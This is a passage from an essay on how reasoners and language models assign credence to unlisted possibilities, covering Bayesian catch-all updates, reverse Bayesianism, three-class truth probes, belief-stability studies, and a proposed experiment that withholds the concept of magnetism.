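The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a historical argument of this kind in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often reach a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the right rivals. Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of them, and he called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His main cases include Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who each overlooked theories of heredity that the evidence of their time also supported. Critics answer that modern science has more people, better instruments and more rigorous tests,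 so past failures may be a poor guide to how scientists do now.

Experience can also help with the likelihood, if the physicist describes the evidence more coarsely. She can't say how probable an old Earth is under an unknown theory, but she might know how often the best listed theory fits badly when a list is incomplete. Suppose such a misfit occurred with 60% of the earlier lists that lacked the right explanation and 15% of those that contained it. With a prior of 0.1, a misfit would raise the catch-all to

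$$\frac{0.1\times 0.60}{0.1\times 0.60+0.9\times 0.15}=0.31.$$

This determines how evidence changes the credence in the catch-all, without any description of what is missing. However, the record probably understates how often lists fail, because a list counts as complete until someone thinks of the missing explanation. The answer also depends on which past lists she treats as similar.

Dessalles suggests that unexpected simplicity is another sign that a list may be incomplete. His measure treats such simplicity as improbability, so a five-digit number that turns out to be 33333 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, because one digit describes what would normally take five. He observes that if the first draw of a national lottery had been 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, most people would have suspected a hidden cause such as a fault or fraud, although a fair draw is as likely to produce that combination as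 any other. Such surprise can raise credence in "something else" before anyone has said what it is.

However, it cannot supply the missing number for the calculation, because Dessalles's values need not follow the rules of probability. For example, he gives five unrelated digits a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for five identical digits.

A language model could use any of these clues. Its training data include many histories of science, from which it could estimate how often experts' lists have been incomplete. But the data also include many exams, whose lists of answers are nearly always complete, so the model's stated credence in "something else" could depend heavily on whether a prompt resembles a research problem or a test.

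### When a new possibility comes into view

Someone may eventually explain the missing concept. Philosophers and economists call becoming aware of a new possibility "awareness growth". It differs from ordinary learning because the new hypothesis had no probability of its own to update. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, the probabilities of the old possibilities should keep the same ratios to each other when new ones appear.

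Suppose a visitor explains nuclear fusion to the physicist in the third row of the table, who gives 0.60 to contraction, 0.15 to burning and 0.25 to the catch-all, "something else". She could move 0.20 from the catch-all to fusion and leave contraction and burning unchanged. If fusion explains the Earth's age very well, she could instead give it 0.70, cut contraction to 0.20 and burning to 0.05, and keep 0.05 for anything still missing. Both changes satisfy the rule because contraction remains four times as probable as burning, so the rule does not determine how much probability fusion should get.

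A new concept may even change the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. A detective might suspect the butler more than the gardener, then think for the first time of a tunnel between the garden and the house. The tunnel adds the possibility that an outsider came through it, but it also makes the gardener a more likely suspect relative to the butler. A new concept can change what the old evidence means, and a rule that fixes the old ratios can't account for this.

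Adding an option to a list is therefore a poor way to simulate awareness growth in a language model. If an experimenter adds "Canberra" to a list of Sydney and Melbourne, the model already has the concept and only gains a new reason to use it. The fault-tree experiments have the same limit, since the students who didn't see the battery branch still knew what a battery was.

### Probes for true, false and neither

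The experiments that come closest to testing a missing concept use statements about which a model should have no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that sorts a model's activations into three classes, whereas the usual probes, like forced-choice questions, allow only two. They argue that the usual probes put truth and falsehood at opposite ends of a single line, so any statement the model does not represent as true must look false.

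They count a statement as "neither" if the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the statement and its negation. To create such statements, they invented names that the models could not have read about. They used a Markov chain, which picks each piece of a word according to how often it follows the previous piece in real words. Most pieces were three letters long. They checked the results against databases of places, drugs and English words, then paired the surviving names at random to produce statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". The other statements concern real cities, medicines and words, and about half of all the statements are negations.

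The probe, sAwMIL, uses the activations at every token, because the relevant information may appear at only one or two of them. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", there is no claim to judge true or false until the word "Latvia". Three classifiers score the tokens for signs of "true", "false" and "neither", and a further step turns the scores into three probabilities that sum to 1.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect classification. The table gives the average coefficient when they trained the probe on one subject and tested it on the same subject or a different one.

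| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe also worked on new subjects, although less well when it was trained only on cities. Two-class probes did worse, even when allowed to abstain on unclear cases, and often classified "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence.

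The models' answers were also less reliable than the probe. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked models to choose the right class, many favoured one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, chose "false" too often. Small changes to the instructions could also change a model's score considerably. The activations held information that the replies often did not reflect, as was the case with the probes that detect unsolvable mathematics problems.

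But the "neither" class is weak evidence of residual credence. If the threshold for support were 0.9, a model with a credence of 0.5 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation would meet the definition, even though it would have no credence left for a third possibility. The probe was also trained on statements already labelled "neither", so it may have learned to detect odd names. Its success across the three subjects does not rule this out, because the same procedure produced the odd names in all of them.

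An intervention can show whether a model uses what a probe detects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations along the probe's "true" direction, which changed the probability of the correct continuation more than the probability of a random one. The effect was almost three times as large as with a standard two-class probe. It would be a better test of residual credence to shift activations along the "neither" direction and measure whether the model becomes more likely to reject every listed answer.

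### How coherent the three probabilities are

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applies the same kind of probe to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It treats "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgement. It also probes conditional statements of the form "Given $x$, $P$", where the model believes $P$ and either believes $x$ or suspends judgement on it.

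In their three-valued logic, such a conditional is true only if $P$ is true and $x$ is not false, so it can't be more likely to be true than $P$ is. If the probe gives "Surat is in India" 0.90 and "Given that Norminsk is in Jamoates, Surat is in India" 0.92, the probabilities are incoherent. There are three other conditions of this kind.

At most 0.21% of the pairs met all four conditions exactly. This figure exaggerates the incoherence, because a violation of a millionth counts as much as one of 0.5. Dies and colleagues therefore calculated how far the nine probabilities for each pair (three for each statement and three for the conditional) were from the nearest coherent set. The median root-mean-square distance was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. Errors of this size are too small to explain a "neither" probability of 0.50, but they might explain one of 0.05.

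Small adjustments do not show that the "neither" probabilities are right. The calibration step makes the three probabilities for one statement sum to 1, so the test concerns only the relations between statements.

The main measure, stability, is the share of conditions $x$ under which the model continues to believe $P$. It typically averaged 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines. Many conditions involved invented names, since the probe had classed between about a third (medicines) and three-fifths (words) of them as "neither". An invented city should have no bearing on where Surat is, so some of the instability is probably a reaction to strange text.

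The measure has some connection with behaviour. The researchers matched beliefs that had similar probabilities, then repeatedly asked the models whether they were sure. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11.

### Invented names and familiar fictions

An invented city differs from a real one in two ways: it doesn't exist, and the model has never read about it. A well-known fictional place differs only in the first way. Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, doesn't exist, but any large model has probably read about it.

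Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of statement in 21 models. They put 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of a prompt as assumed beliefs, then asked whether an ordinary true statement was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the added text but not with it. For example, a model that accepted 200 true statements and then stopped accepting 110 of them would have a retraction rate of 0.55.

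Invented names generally affected the models more than familiar fictional names did, and the retraction rate was often above 0.5. One set of invented names followed the letter patterns of the fictional ones, so spelling alone is less likely to explain the difference. The models therefore respond differently to names that probably appeared in their training data than to names that did not.

The response is harder to interpret. "False" and "neither" both counted as retractions, so a high retraction rate doesn't show that the models moved towards suspended judgement. A prompt that opens with a hundred claims about places like Norminsk could also make a model less likely to call any later statement true. The retracted statements tended to involve ambiguity, technical terms or obscure concepts, which suggests that the models first retracted the statements on which their information was weakest.

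Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, has found more specific signals. Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google's Gemma 2 models have separate internal features for names they can recall facts about and names they can't. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made a model decline questions about famous ones, and strengthening the other made it invent facts about unknown ones. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tends to decline by default unless it recognises a name. These interventions are better evidence than a probe alone that a model's answers depend on whether it recognises a name.

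### Why an unfamiliar name is an easier case

In all of these tests, the prompt includes the unfamiliar item. "Staakess", for example, is an odd sequence of tokens, which is a sign that the model has no information about it. The physicist would have had a similar sign if someone had asked her in 1860 whether nuclear fusion makes the Sun shine, because she would have noticed that she didn't understand the phrase. A list that contains only burning and contraction gives her no such sign, because she knows every word on it.

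A model also already has most of the concepts it needs to interpret an invented name. Given text about the city of Staakess, it has the concept of a city, and it has learned that cities have streets and inhabitants and that each is normally in one country. It lacks only a fact about one supposed city. The invented words, as in "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging", are closer to a case of a missing concept, but they don't refer to any real concept that the model could lack.

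In their 2026 study, Dies and colleagues can't inspect the models' training data, so they treat the invented statements as intentionally unfamiliar claims, not as a direct test of what the data lacked. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that facts from after a model's training ended would be a more natural test. A new prime minister would be a missing fact rather than a missing concept, although a newly discovered kind of particle might be both.

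A model could thus recognise every invented name and still treat every familiar-looking list as complete. Another model might have no special response to odd names but raise its credence in "something else" when none of the listed theories fits the evidence. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence of success on the other.

### Withholding a concept

A direct test would be to train a model on texts that lack a concept and then show it evidence that only this concept explains. This would be feasible in a simulated world. Suppose the training texts describe thousands of episodes in which balls move because someone pushes them or they roll downhill, and magnetism never occurs. The experimenter trains a second model on the same texts plus episodes with magnets.

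Both models then read that iron balls repeatedly rolled uphill towards a certain stone, with nobody near them, while wooden balls stayed where they were. They have to divide their probability between "pushed", "rolled downhill" and "something else". The second model should give nearly all of it to "something else", because it knows what the other cause is. The experiment measures how the first model divides its probability.

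Several comparisons would make the result informative:

- In some episodes, a listed cause explains the movement, so the probability of "something else" should stay low.
- In others, the balls move erratically because of a faulty camera, which the list includes as a cause. If "something else" rises just as much here, the model is reacting to strangeness and not to the failure of the listed causes.
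- The training texts should include earlier lists of causes, some of which turned out to be incomplete. Varying that share from 5% to 30%, say, would show whether the model learns a prior for the catch-all from past failures.

The experimenter would know how often magnets operate in the simulated world, so they could calculate the ideal probability of "something else". Holding the first model to that figure would be unfair, because it cannot know how well magnetism predicts the evidence. It would be fairer to test whether the model raises its probability of "something else" when the listed causes fit the evidence badly, and whether the increase is roughly what the record of earlier misfits would justify.

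The experimenter would also have to check that the model really lacks the concept. A model that reasons at length might combine "pull" with "stone" and arrive at something like magnetism by itself. It would then have credence in a particular hypothesis it had just generated, which would be an interesting success but should be counted separately. The experimenter could ask for an immediate probability and afterwards sample many explanations to see whether any resembles magnetism, which would help to distinguish the two outcomes.

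This is harder with natural texts. Removing every passage on magnetism from a web-sized collection would still leave mentions of compasses, fridge magnets and "magnetic personalities". Texts written before a concept was introduced avoid this problem, and a model trained on them could stand in for the physicist of 1860. But such collections are comparatively small, so if the model ignored a misfit between the evidence and the listed explanations, the cause might be poor reasoning rather than the missing concept. Testing the model first on puzzles from its own period, with a known explanation left off the list, would show whether it could detect a misfit.

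Finally, the experimenter would explain magnetism to the first model and ask again. If the model had given 0.30 to "something else", most of that should now go to magnetism, and the experimenter could check whether "pushed" and "rolled downhill" keep their old ratio. A model that had given "something else" 0.02 and now gives magnetism 0.95 would have understood the explanation, but before hearing it, the model would have left almost no credence for unlisted causes.
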